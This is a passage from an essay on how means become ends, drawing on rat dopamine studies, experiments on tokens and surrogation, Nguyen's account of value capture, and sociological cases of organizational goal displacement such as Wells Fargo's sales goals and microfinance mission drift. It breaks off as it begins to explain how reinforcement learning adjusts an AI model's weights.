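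Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region important for motivation, in five rats from each line over six days. In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank. The goal-trackers showed no such shift, although they learned equally well. Eleven ordinary rats showed the same division. The team then trained rats from both lines for seven sessions on a drug that blocks dopamine, and tested them without it in an eighth. The rats from the sign-tracking line had not learned to approach the lever, but those from the goal-tracking line went to the food tray as readily as rats that had never received the drug.

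These results suggest that an animal can learn that one thing leads to another without coming to want the first thing, and that dopamine matters much more for the wanting than for the learning. If human brains work similarly, this would help explain why many people use money all their lives without becoming misers.

Later work has complicated the account of dopamine's role. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* still favours the incentive theory, partly because silencing dopamine cells while the cue was present disrupted only sign-tracking. But Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors* reports that inhibiting dopamine when the reward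 arrived also blocked sign-tracking. A prediction error would occur at that moment, so dopamine may act as a teaching signal after all, at least in animals that learn to want the cue.

For terminalization, it matters more whether the wanting survives after the reward loses its value. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, taught 48 rats that a lever came before a drop of sugar water. They then split the rats into two matched groups and, with the lever absent, made one group ill after drinking sugar water. Many rats in this group later refused to drink it. When the lever appeared again without sugar water, the group was less inclined to visit the place where the sugar water used to arrive, but at least as keen on the lever as before. This is what one would expect of a model-free learner.

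*Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* reports a different result from a tougher test. The experimenters paired the reward with illness four or five times in the setting where they later tested the rats. The rats' interest in both the lever and the food's location then fell sharply.

So a rat keeps pressing the lever when it learns somewhere else that the reward has gone bad, but may stop after repeated bad experiences in the place where the lever is. In the terms used earlier for Ngo's objection, the old goal's control over the rat's behaviour has weakened but not vanished. Similarly, a miser might ignore a sermon about money but still learn from years of disappointing purchases.

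The rats got their food whether or not they touched the lever, so the lever was not a means of getting it. The experiments show how a sign of something good can become attractive, but it is a further inference that people's means become ends in the same way.

People seem to differ in somewhat the same way as the rats. Schad and colleagues showed 129 men pictures, each followed on the other side of the screen by a coin that meant a gain or loss of up to two euros. They classed the men who looked most at pictures that promised money as sign-trackers, and those who looked most towards the place where the money would appear as goal-trackers, with a third of the men in each group. Brain scans of the sign-trackers showed a reward prediction error that the researchers couldn't detect in the goal-trackers. The goal-trackers' brains responded more strongly when an unexpected coin appeared, regardless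 of its value, which suggests model-based learning.

This fits the research on rats, but it provides little evidence about values. Looking at a picture for a second or two is very different from loving it, and even the sign-trackers seemed to combine both kinds of learning.

### Points, chocolates and measures

Experiments on how people earn rewards are closer to everyday life. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studies the effect of a "medium", a token such as points or money that people receive for their effort and can exchange for something they want. The token is worthless in itself, so adding one shouldn't change which of two jobs people choose if each job still leads to the same reward.

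AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes one of the experiments. Students could work for six minutes and receive a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or work for seven minutes and receive a gallon of pistachio. Most took the shorter job. Other students had the same choice, except that the shorter job earned 60 points, which they could exchange for the vanilla, and the longer job earned 100 points, which they could exchange for the pistachio. The longer job was much more popular with this group, although students generally preferred vanilla. The extra points led people to work longer for ice cream they liked less.

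Hsee and colleagues conclude that a medium can create three illusions. It can make an option look better than it is, as the points did with the pistachio. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, because the tokens are guaranteed even if the prize is not. And it can make returns look steady when they are diminishing.

An invented example shows how harmful the last of these could be. Suppose that someone who works *h* hours a week gets √*h* units of enjoyment from the pay, and that each hour adds an eighth of a unit of tiredness. The best choice is 16 hours, which brings 4 units of enjoyment and 2 of tiredness. But every hour adds the same amount of pay, so someone who judges the next hour by its pay may see no reason to stop at 16. At 64 hours, the enjoyment and the tiredness are both 8 units, so the work brings no net benefit.

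In 2013 Christopher Hsee and other colleagues looked for this kind of excess in a study of what they call overearning. For five minutes at a computer, participants could either listen to pleasant music or earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise. They then had five minutes to eat the chocolates, and couldn't take any away. Some participants had to listen to much less noise than others to earn each chocolate. On average, these high earners predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates, then earned 10.74 and ate fewer than half of them. The low earners listened to about as much noise but earned far fewer chocolates. People in both groups seem to have worked until they were tired of it, whether or not they had enough.

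Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning*, a blog post from a management consultancy, argues that the study was too narrow and too flawed to support such general conclusions about people. The complaint about narrowness is fair. Five minutes of noise may reveal little about a career, where people also work for status, company and security. People can also save money for an uncertain future, whereas the participants knew they would lose any chocolates they didn't eat. But that rule is also the design's strength, because it rules out saving, the usual excuse for earning too much.

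The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler have studied a related mistake among managers, which they call surrogation. A company might want loyal customers and use a satisfaction survey to see whether it has them. A manager who surrogates starts to treat the survey score as if it were loyalty. In an experiment published in 2012, people acting as managers surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. In a study published in 2013, people surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy. Both results suggest that a measure is less likely to replace a goal if people have another way to keep the goal in mind.

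None of these experiments quite shows terminalization. The students probably didn't value the points themselves, and would have lost interest if they could no longer exchange them for ice cream. The people earning chocolates may have been absent-minded, and a manager who confuses a survey with loyalty still has the same goal but is mistaken about how to reach it. The experiments do show that people can, within minutes, pursue a token or a measure well past its usefulness, even without greed or a rival. A better test would be to tell people their points had become worthless and see how many kept earning them.

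### Value capture

Such a mistake could become permanent if people live with a measure for years. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore step-counting Fitbits on a holiday in Europe with a friend. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily total. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. An agreement with others wouldn't have helped, since nobody was competing with them and their friend would have been delighted to have dinner.

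Value capture happens, on Nguyen's account, when three conditions hold:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
- Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simpler, standardized or numerical one.
- That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

People can be captured by choice, as when someone buys a Fitbit in the hope of becoming obsessed with steps, and succeeds. They can also be captured without having had a settled value to begin with, because they may adopt a ready-made value instead of working out their own.

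After a means becomes an end, people sometimes describe their values differently, like someone who took up a career for joy and now openly cares only about the money. In other cases, their description stays the same. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by its citations and then write more papers like the highly cited ones. Nguyen calls this application capture. It closely resembles surrogation, and it would be easy to miss in a survey because the academic would give the same answers as before.

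A person can use a measure without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines using a Fitbit because "feeling good in my body" is too vague to guide a busy day. After a few months, he asks whether he is happier and moves more easily. If not, he changes the target or puts the device away. He follows the measure day to day but judges it by his fuller idea of health. He suspects that many cases of capture start this way, and that the person then stops asking the question. Some Fitbit users told him they realized years later that they had forgotten why they started.

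Nguyen thinks that crisp values have an advantage in both private reasoning and public justification. In private, they are easier to think with. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a statement if it is familiar or in a clear typeface, apparently because they mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth. Nguyen suggests that numbers benefit from the same mistake. This is a plausible conjecture, but findings about typefaces are weak evidence about what people want out of life.

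His other explanation for the private appeal of numbers comes from games. Players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it. People rarely get that relief in ordinary life. Someone who adopts a score as a goal can enjoy that clarity at work or on a run, but only by leaving out whatever the score doesn't measure.

Numbers are easier to defend in public than personal reasons for valuing something. A stranger will more easily understand that your school has moved up ten places in the rankings than why an odd old comedy means so much to you. Large institutions need numbers that people can understand without knowing the background, so they supply plenty of them. Once everyone in a profession has adopted the same number, people have to explain themselves to their colleagues only if they care about something else.

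Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings appeared, schools had distinct missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities, and applicants had to find out about each school and think about what they wanted from it. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them, and most schools gave up their distinct missions to improve their rank.

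The schools had little choice, since any that dropped in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants. Much of their problem may therefore have been a coordination failure. Nguyen treats the applicants as the clearer case of capture. Some had a practical reason to care about the rankings, since employers also look at them, but he reports that a majority seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. Online discussions are imperfect evidence of this, since people who obsess over rankings are probably more likely to take part.

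Another of his cases has less to do with practical rewards. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report alongside it, warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, most people ignored the report, and governments became very eager to climb the ranking, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on it. But governments may have wanted the prestige of a high rank, and so may still have been using the index as a means.

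Nguyen also described his own value capture in an interview around the release of his 2026 book *The Score*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He went into philosophy because he loved strange questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments, and he became obsessed with moving up. High-ranking journals tended to publish small technical points, so he wrote about those and was miserable. Eventually he realized that he had turned down better-paid careers for the love of philosophy and was now writing philosophy he hated.

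A single memoir can't show how common this is, but unlike the experiments, it can show a change that lasted for years, spoiled what he had entered the profession for, and was still reversible. His original love of philosophy must have survived in some form, or he would have had no reason to be unhappy with his success.

### When is the change a loss?

Mill didn't think such changes were bad in general, because he thought life would be poor if we could enjoy only what we wanted at birth. His best example is virtue. On his view, people first behave well because it brings them pleasure or protects them from pain. In time, some come to love virtue for itself and will do the right thing even when it brings no reward. Everyone around them is better off because they can rely on such a person. Bostrom's agent that deliberately makes promise-keeping a final goal would gain in the same way.

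Allport gives a more touching example of a young mother who doesn't want her baby and looks after it only because she fears the law and the neighbours. Through years of care she comes to love the child, and she goes on loving it even when it has grown up to be a disgrace and a burden. Caring for the child was a means and has become an end, as money does for the miser, but it would be odd to wish she still had her original motives.

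We need some way to tell good changes from bad ones, and Mill's was to look at the consequences for everyone. He would tolerate the love of money, power or fame up to the point where it does more harm than good, and encourage the love of virtue without limit. This is a sensible test of which desires a society should encourage, but it may miss what went wrong for Nguyen, because his technical papers may have been useful to other philosophers, and he says that some such work is very valuable.

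Nguyen looks instead at whether people have fitted a value to their own lives. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that we learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how living with them feels. Interest and delight suggest that a goal suits us, and boredom that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he began with the usual aim of doing harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. He then started to look for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from them happy. Similarly, a friend introduced him to jazz, and he gradually found his own reasons to love it. In both cases the value came from other people, but he kept adjusting it, whereas Fitbit users can't adjust how the device counts steps.

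A common reply is that people often choose value capture. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that turning dull tasks into games makes them fun, and many people buy a Fitbit because they don't trust themselves to exercise without one. Nguyen admits that this may be a good bargain. He also gave up an earlier version of his argument, which relied on a loss of autonomy, because it couldn't allow for how much of anyone's values come from other people. He now argues that consenting to a value doesn't make it suit the person who adopts it. He compares adopting such a value to accepting a phone's licence agreement, whose terms one must accept or reject as a whole.

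John Owens and Alan Cribb, who also write about Fitbits, worry less about the devices' effect on deliberation. They think such devices may well help people think through their health choices, but can't remove the social inequalities that stop people from acting on those choices. Nguyen replies that the devices can damage people's thinking too. Both views could be right about different users, since someone who reviews their step count every few months may learn a lot from it.

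Virtue is the harder problem for Nguyen. Suppose a woman's parents taught her never to lie, and she has followed the rule ever since without adapting it to her personality. Her honesty comes close to meeting his definition of capture. But we don't usually want people to tailor their honesty, and someone who relaxed the rule whenever it made her miserable wouldn't be very honest. Mill wanted the love of virtue to harden into habit for this reason. Nguyen can answer that some standardized values are worth their drawbacks, as he says about shared targets for vaccination. That is reasonable, but it means that an unadapted value isn't necessarily a worse one. His argument works best for exercise, music and the choice of a career, where people differ in what suits them and nobody else needs them to be predictable.

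The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, suggests another test, which is whether the preference lasts. He would call an addictive proxy a "hijacker" if it produces only a temporary preference, as when someone badly wants a drink in the evening but wishes all morning that they didn't. For him, a goal is whatever survives these temporary preferences, and he accepts that a proxy can become a goal in its own right if it survives them.

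Ainslie's test separates an addict's craving from an ordinary desire, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what is good for people. But it can't identify a bad change that is permanent, so a miser who loves money constantly for 40 years passes.

The most useful question may be what happened to the older end. The mother in Allport's example had wanted only to stay out of trouble, so she lost nothing she had reason to keep. Nguyen's success made him unhappy because he had lost something he still cared about. For the same reason, two people can come to value the same means and fare differently, as when two runners become devoted to their times but only one gives up friends for it.

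Even this question is hard to answer once the change is complete. Nguyen points out that a captured person can be wholehearted and full of energy, so we can't always rely on regret or boredom to reveal a loss. If such a person is thriving, Nguyen's argument gives little reason to object, because Nguyen values tailoring only for the better lives it leads to. The shop owner may be content with the rising total and not want the old life back. But the children whose birthdays the owner missed were part of the original purpose, and they can still say what they lost.

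## How organizations lose sight of their purposes

The owner of the only shop in the street could at least notice the change and go home earlier. A large organization has no single mind that could notice this. Its purpose may be written in a charter, but its decisions come from thousands of people who also want a salary, a promotion or a quiet life. Sociologists have studied how such decisions stop serving an organization's purpose for more than a century, mostly by examining single organizations in detail.

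### Leaders who need the organization

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. His critique of the party drew on his inside knowledge, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was committed to democracy, so Michels treated it as a hard case. If even the Social Democrats came under the rule of a few leaders, other organizations probably would too.

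In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels argued that large parties come to be ruled by a few leaders. Hundreds of thousands of members can't meet to decide every question, so they elect delegates and hire officials. The officials learn to run meetings, budgets and newspapers, and soon know much more about the party than the members do. Most members are busy, or grateful that someone else is doing the work, and keep the same people in office. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy and summarized it as "Who says organization says oligarchy," a line quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*.

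Rule by a few isn't in itself goal displacement, since the few might work hard for the revolution. But Michels also thought the leaders' interests had changed. A worker who became a full-time official usually stopped being working class, as Jacobin explains, because the party gave him an income and a standing that he couldn't easily find elsewhere. Such leaders had an interest in the organization's survival and growth, according to another entry, *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*. A revolution might get the party banned and its funds seized. Michels concluded that the organization had changed from a means into an end.

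Michels could observe who held the party's posts and how cautious the party had become, but he had to infer the officials' motives. In August 1914, after years of opposing militarism, the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war. In a later edition of his book, Michels attributed this to self-preservation. The vote fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many of the members believed Russia was about to invade.

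The best-known exception to the iron law is the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties inside the union regularly voted each other out of office. Printers were well paid and proud of their trade, so a leader who lost an election could return to printing without losing much. The union shows that the law has exceptions, but it also supports Michels's explanation that leaders cling to an organization when it gives them something they can't get outside it.

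### Rules that outlive their reasons

Michels's officials had something to protect, whereas the American sociologist Robert Merton wrote about officials who lose sight of a purpose because they are conscientious. His 1940 essay on them is reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957).

An office that handles thousands of cases needs staff who reliably follow its rules. To ensure this, it encourages a stronger devotion to the rules than most cases require, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Staff then come to care about the details of the rules instead of the aims of the office. They apply a rule even to cases that nobody foresaw when it was written, and in those cases the habits that usually make the office efficient make it inefficient.

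Merton describes this as an instrumental value becoming a terminal one, which is terminalization in almost the same words. He presents his account as complementing Allport's explanation of what happens in a person's mind by explaining which surroundings encourage it.

His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica at Little America, the base of Byrd's American expedition. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had been out of the country, because treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on a territorial claim, which was not its job. The case is better evidence that a rule can produce a silly result than that officials valued the rule for its own sake.

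Merton also blames displacement partly on how officials' careers work and on a lack of competition. Promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension all reward officials for staying out of trouble. Because colleagues hardly compete for promotion, they get on well and defend each other, sometimes against the public or their own elected chiefs. One tactic was to bring an overbearing new chief more documents than he could sign, let alone read. The public can do little about this, because people who dislike a shop can go to another one but can't choose a different naturalization bureau.

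The essay contains no measurements, and Peter Blau later explained the same behaviour differently, after watching officials at work in two American government agencies for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). He thought that officials clung to rules when they felt insecure and adapted them sensibly when they felt secure. If Blau is right, many rigid officials follow rules to avoid blame rather than because they value the rules, and would happily bend one if someone senior promised to take responsibility.

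### Support at a price

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, supply electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. Private power companies challenged it in court, and many local people distrusted anything the federal government ran. Philip Selznick did fieldwork there in the early 1940s and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949.

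Selznick attributed the TVA's survival partly to co-optation, his term for bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking so that they don't threaten it. The TVA left much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their county agents, who ran the farms that tested its new fertilizers. Both had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers. In return, the TVA gained influential local allies who would defend it and its electricity programme.

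The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had allies with their own ideas about farming. Tenant farmers and the black agricultural colleges got little from its farm programme. The TVA sided with the farm lobby against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil. Its own agricultural staff opposed its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and the TVA gave that policy up.

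Selznick saw these alliances and policies firsthand. He inferred that the need for support had produced them, and that the people who made the bargain had not foreseen where it would lead. *Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a reanalysis by the sociologist Richard Colignon, instead stresses political conflict and domination in the TVA's early years. This reading has some merit. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three original directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, which housed one of those agricultural colleges. The farm interests therefore had an ally helping to run the TVA from the start and didn't have to capture it from outside.

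The case suggests that better agreements may not prevent displacement. The TVA and the local elites reached an agreement, and both sides largely kept it. By Selznick's account, the TVA gave up some of its original purposes as its part of the agreement.

### After the job is done

Most organizations never finish their work, so nobody learns whether they would close if they did. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity famous for its March of Dimes appeals, came close to finishing. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to defeat polio, and it funded Jonas Salk, whose vaccine proved safe and effective in 1955. By 1954, according to PBS, it was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although heart disease, cancer and several other conditions were larger threats than polio.

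Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, saw the difficulty early. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008) reports that in 1951 he compared himself to the head of General Motors just before someone declares his car obsolete. He invited Melvin Glasser, a former colleague, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. The foundation commissioned surveys of the public and its own volunteers, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 local chapter leaders.

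David Sills drew on the Columbia research for his book *The Volunteers* (1957). According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation faced the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills found that many volunteers already saw the foundation as more than a campaign against one disease and valued it as a way for ordinary people to work together on a health problem. He expected it to take up a new goal successfully. Sociologists call this change of goal "goal succession", to distinguish it from goal displacement.

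The way the foundation chose its new goal supports both descriptions. Glasser drew up 28 criteria. An essential one was that the problem should threaten people everywhere and of every class, because the foundation depended on small gifts. In an oral history at Columbia University, a speaker recalls that O'Connor called mental health the greatest problem facing Americans on the day of the vaccine announcement. Yet the foundation rejected it, partly because its leaders couldn't see what volunteers would do and expected fundraising to be hard. They rejected the problems of old age for similar reasons. In 1958 they announced a broader programme that included arthritis and birth defects.

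So the existing organization strongly influenced the choice of goal. That may be reasonable, since a charity with expertise in viruses and 3,100 local chapters should look for problems they can help solve. To judge the choice, one would have to know whether the same people and money could have done more good elsewhere, but the foundation's surveys were mostly about what supporters would support.

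The change was also expensive. Donations had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for such care, but he ended the policy in 1960 while continuing to fund research. This decision looks the most like displacement, because the foundation had set out to help those patients, though it could no longer afford to do everything.

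In 1964 the foundation handed its arthritis work to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation, because medical specialists feared that two competing charities would confuse the public and waste money. A charity interested only in its own size would have been unlikely to do this. Baghdady and Maddock date the recovery of donations to 1965, when the foundation concentrated on birth defects.

The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost support once the government introduced Social Security. Sheldon Messinger described in 1955 how its remaining leaders tried to keep it going by selling vitamins and organizing social events. Selling vitamins did nothing to get anyone a pension, whereas the polio charity had taken up another health problem.

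### Who joins, stays and rises

It is hard to tell from such studies whether an organization's members changed or were replaced by different people. Merton himself asked whether bureaucracies select people who are especially submissive or domineering, and whether holding office makes people more domineering. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that selection matters a great deal. People apply to organizations that appeal to them, organizations hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the staff grow more alike even if nobody changes.

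Promotion sorts employees further. Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several American corporations in the early 1980s for *Moral Mazes* (1988). They told him that everyone above a certain level was competent, so promotion depended on pleasing the boss, fitting in and being associated with good numbers. Managers changed jobs often, so they could improve their numbers by skimping on a plant's maintenance and move up before anything broke. Whoever was in charge when something broke took the blame.

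Those managers were competing with each other for posts, and some might have welcomed a pact to look after their plants, but no rival company forced them to neglect the plants. Neglect worked for them because their superiors rewarded this year's figures and didn't trace next year's breakdown to the person who had caused it. Interviews can't show whether successful managers learned to behave like this or had always been inclined to, and Jackall heard mainly from people who had stayed.

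Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested the old joke that organizations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. They had records from 2005 to 2011 for 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms. Of these workers, 1,553 became managers. A worker who sold twice as much as an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month.

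To judge the managers, the economists compared how much the same worker sold under different bosses, so that no manager got credit for inheriting a good team. If one promoted manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each subordinate sold about 6.1% less under the manager with the higher sales. This estimate is imprecise, being significant only at the 10% level, but the effect was slightly larger and clearer among managers who took over a team of strangers.

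Stronger sellers also made worse managers when Benson and colleagues compared people who got promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many others that month. This comparison addresses the possibility that firms promote weak sellers only after seeing signs of exceptional talent for management, which would make weak sellers look like better managers than they usually are. The economists estimate that average managerial quality would have been 30% higher if firms had chosen managers solely to maximize it. Firms could have considered how often people had shared sales with colleagues, which predicted good management but didn't consistently help anyone get promoted.

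Promoting people based on their sales need not have been a mistake, because the hope of promotion makes everyone sell harder. Firms gave sales less weight in promotions when managers led large teams or when commissions already rewarded selling. So the firms seem to have adjusted the rule as its benefits and drawbacks changed, as people do with a means they still control. The data also measure only how much people sold, not what they cared about.

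An advantage of that size would still compound over several promotions if it favoured people with particular values. Suppose that a fifth of recruits care more about the numbers than about the customers, and that this makes them 32% more likely than the others to win each promotion. Four promotions multiply the ratio of these recruits to the others by 1.32^4, or about 3, so their share rises from 20% at the bottom to 43% at the top without anyone's values changing, as with the charity's growth-seeking units. If they are twice as likely to win each promotion, their share reaches 80%.

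### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, a metric determined how staff worked and whom their managers admired. The bank prided itself on cross-selling, which means persuading existing customers to take more products. Its retail customers held almost six products each on average, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report*. This number was meant to show how deep the bank's relationships with its customers were.

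Wells Fargo's independent directors hired a law firm to find out what had gone wrong at the bank, and the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) sets out the results. Sales goals in the branches generally rose every year. Employees feared losing their jobs if they missed the goals, and in the worst areas some managers called their staff several times a day to check on sales. Employees responded by selling products that customers didn't need or, in some cases, by opening accounts that customers hadn't agreed to. Those who sold the most were the most likely to be praised, rewarded and held up as models.

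By September 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices. It later agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* reports that the practices involved thousands of employees and produced millions of accounts or products. According to a department settlement document, staff often created false records and misused customers' identities.

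The most useful evidence is the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. The sales goals gave no credit for raising this share. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. It rose from 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of the goals and began to police sales more closely, and passed 95% by 2016. The bank made both changes at about the same time, so which helped more can't be determined from the figures.

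For years, the bank kept its sales goals despite evidence against them, which is the loss of control that marks displacement. Lincoln Daily News' *'Best banker in America'* (2017) reports that in 2004 the bank's own investigators recommended abolishing the goals and that no one acted. Regional leaders later complained that the goals led to accounts that customers neither needed nor used. Senior leaders accepted those accounts as a by-product of selling and blamed the fraud on bad employees. The bank kept the goals until the scandal of 2016.

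It is less clear what end the sales goals displaced. The directors contrast them with the bank's official statement of its values, but offer little evidence that the statement ever governed what the branches did. The bank's purpose may always have been profit, but an empty account earns a bank almost nothing, so leaders who counted one as a success had confused the measure with what it stood for. Accounting researchers call this mistake surrogation.

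Investors added to the pressure, since they admired the bank for its cross-selling. Rival banks are a less convincing explanation. Wells Fargo dropped its product sales goals without waiting for other banks to do the same, and it could presumably have done so in 2004, before the scandal made keeping them so costly. The directors, though, were judging a failure that happened while they oversaw the bank, and they place most of the blame on the managers of the retail bank, who kept the number of dismissals from them.

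### Microfinance as a test

Microfinance offers a fairer sample than Wells Fargo, which became a famous case because it went wrong. Researchers can follow many microfinance lenders at once instead of picking out the scandals. These lenders make small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later pursued profit so they could grow without donations. Critics feared "mission drift", a gradual move towards richer customers, because one loan of $1,000 costs much less to administer than ten loans of $100.

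The Mexican lender Compartamos seemed to confirm the fear. It began as a charity, became a bank, and sold shares to the public in 2007, earning its early investors a fortune. At the time, its borrowers were paying roughly 100% interest a year, including tax.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked for a general pattern in eleven years of data on lenders that rating agencies had assessed in many countries. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted towards city customers or from group to individual lending. But lenders tended to make larger loans when their average profit or average costs rose. Mersland and Strøm concluded that a lender could resist drift by becoming more efficient, so that it could afford to make small loans.

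Other results are less reassuring. Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch (2007) compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, the larger ones made bigger loans and lent less to women. That comparison can't show that any one lender had changed. An industry-wide average can hide such a change, because it can stay level if old lenders drift towards richer customers while new ones start with the poor.

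Average loan size is also a doubtful measure of whether a lender is keeping to its mission, as Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz argued in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011). Poor customers who repay a small loan often take a larger one next time, and lenders may take on richer customers to pay for serving poorer ones. Suppose a lender with 1,000 poor borrowers, each with a $100 loan, adds 200 richer borrowers with $1,000 loans. Its average loan rises from $100 to $250, although it still serves every poor borrower.

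In a 2005 theoretical model, Craig McIntosh and Bruce Wydick showed that a new competitor can end this kind of subsidy by taking away the profitable customers whose interest pays for the smallest loans. The original lender then has to drop its poorest borrowers, even if its staff care about them as much as ever. If all the lenders want to serve the poor, they could benefit from agreeing to share the profitable customers, so this version of drift may be a coordination failure.

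In a 2019 study of a single lender, Leif Atle Beisland, Bert D'Espallier and Mersland found that more experienced loan officers served fewer vulnerable clients, a pattern they called "personal mission drift". Officers may have become less idealistic, or learned which clients made their targets easier to reach. They may also have kept the same clients as those clients grew richer, in which case the pattern would be a sign of success.

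Overall, the research gives little support to the idea that microfinance lenders inevitably abandon the poor, but it identifies conditions that push them to do so, especially high costs. Some of this pressure comes from outside the lenders.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

Some theorists would deny that an organization has a purpose of its own to lose. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), treat an organization as a coalition of people who want different things and keep bargaining over what to do. The organization's "goal" at any moment is whatever they have settled on. If so, a change of goal means that some members gained influence and others lost it.

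It is hard to say that the TVA lost sight of its purpose, because its directors disagreed about what that purpose was from the beginning. This matters much less for the polio foundation, where the founder, the donors and the volunteers all wanted to end polio. One can usually tell whether a stated purpose ever affected an organization's decisions from what it spent money on and what it refused to do. Where members never shared a purpose, it is better to ask who lost out and whether anyone had promised them something.

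A more damaging objection is that scholars choose organizations that have changed in interesting ways. They are less likely to study one that has kept its purpose, such as a lifeboat charity that has spent a century rescuing people from the sea. The classic studies therefore show several ways an organization can lose its purpose, but they can't show how often this happens.

To test whether rivalry is the main cause of displacement, researchers would choose organizations with the same purpose, some protected from rivals and others exposed, before knowing how they turned out. They would measure how well each one served its purpose by something that earns nobody a bonus, such as the number of empty accounts at Wells Fargo. They would also record who joined, left and was promoted, to tell whether people changed or were replaced. If rivalry is the main cause, the protected organizations should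 stay closer to their purpose. If the main causes are internal, they should drift just as far, or farther if Merton is right that customers' ability to leave helps keep an organization to its purpose.

In the 1990s the government made English hospitals compete for contracts, and some had many more rivals nearby than others. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage reported in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that in areas with more competition, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. Buyers could see waiting times and prices much more easily than the quality of care, so competition seems to have led hospitals to prioritize what buyers could measure.

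After reforms in 2006, hospitals received fixed prices and patients could choose where to go. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. So rivals can push an organization away from its purpose or back towards it, depending on what they compete over. Neither study shows how far a hospital would drift with no rivals, because each measures only the effect of more competition.

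## How training can make an AI system value means

Training an AI model comes close to testing whether goals drift without competition, which researchers can't test in a hospital because they can't remove all its rivals. A developer gives a single model tasks, scores its behavior and adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer may have competitors, but the model can change without having to beat another model.

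An AI model of this kind is a network of up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to a high reward more likely. This process selects among habits within one model, much as the charity's budget selects among units within one organization.

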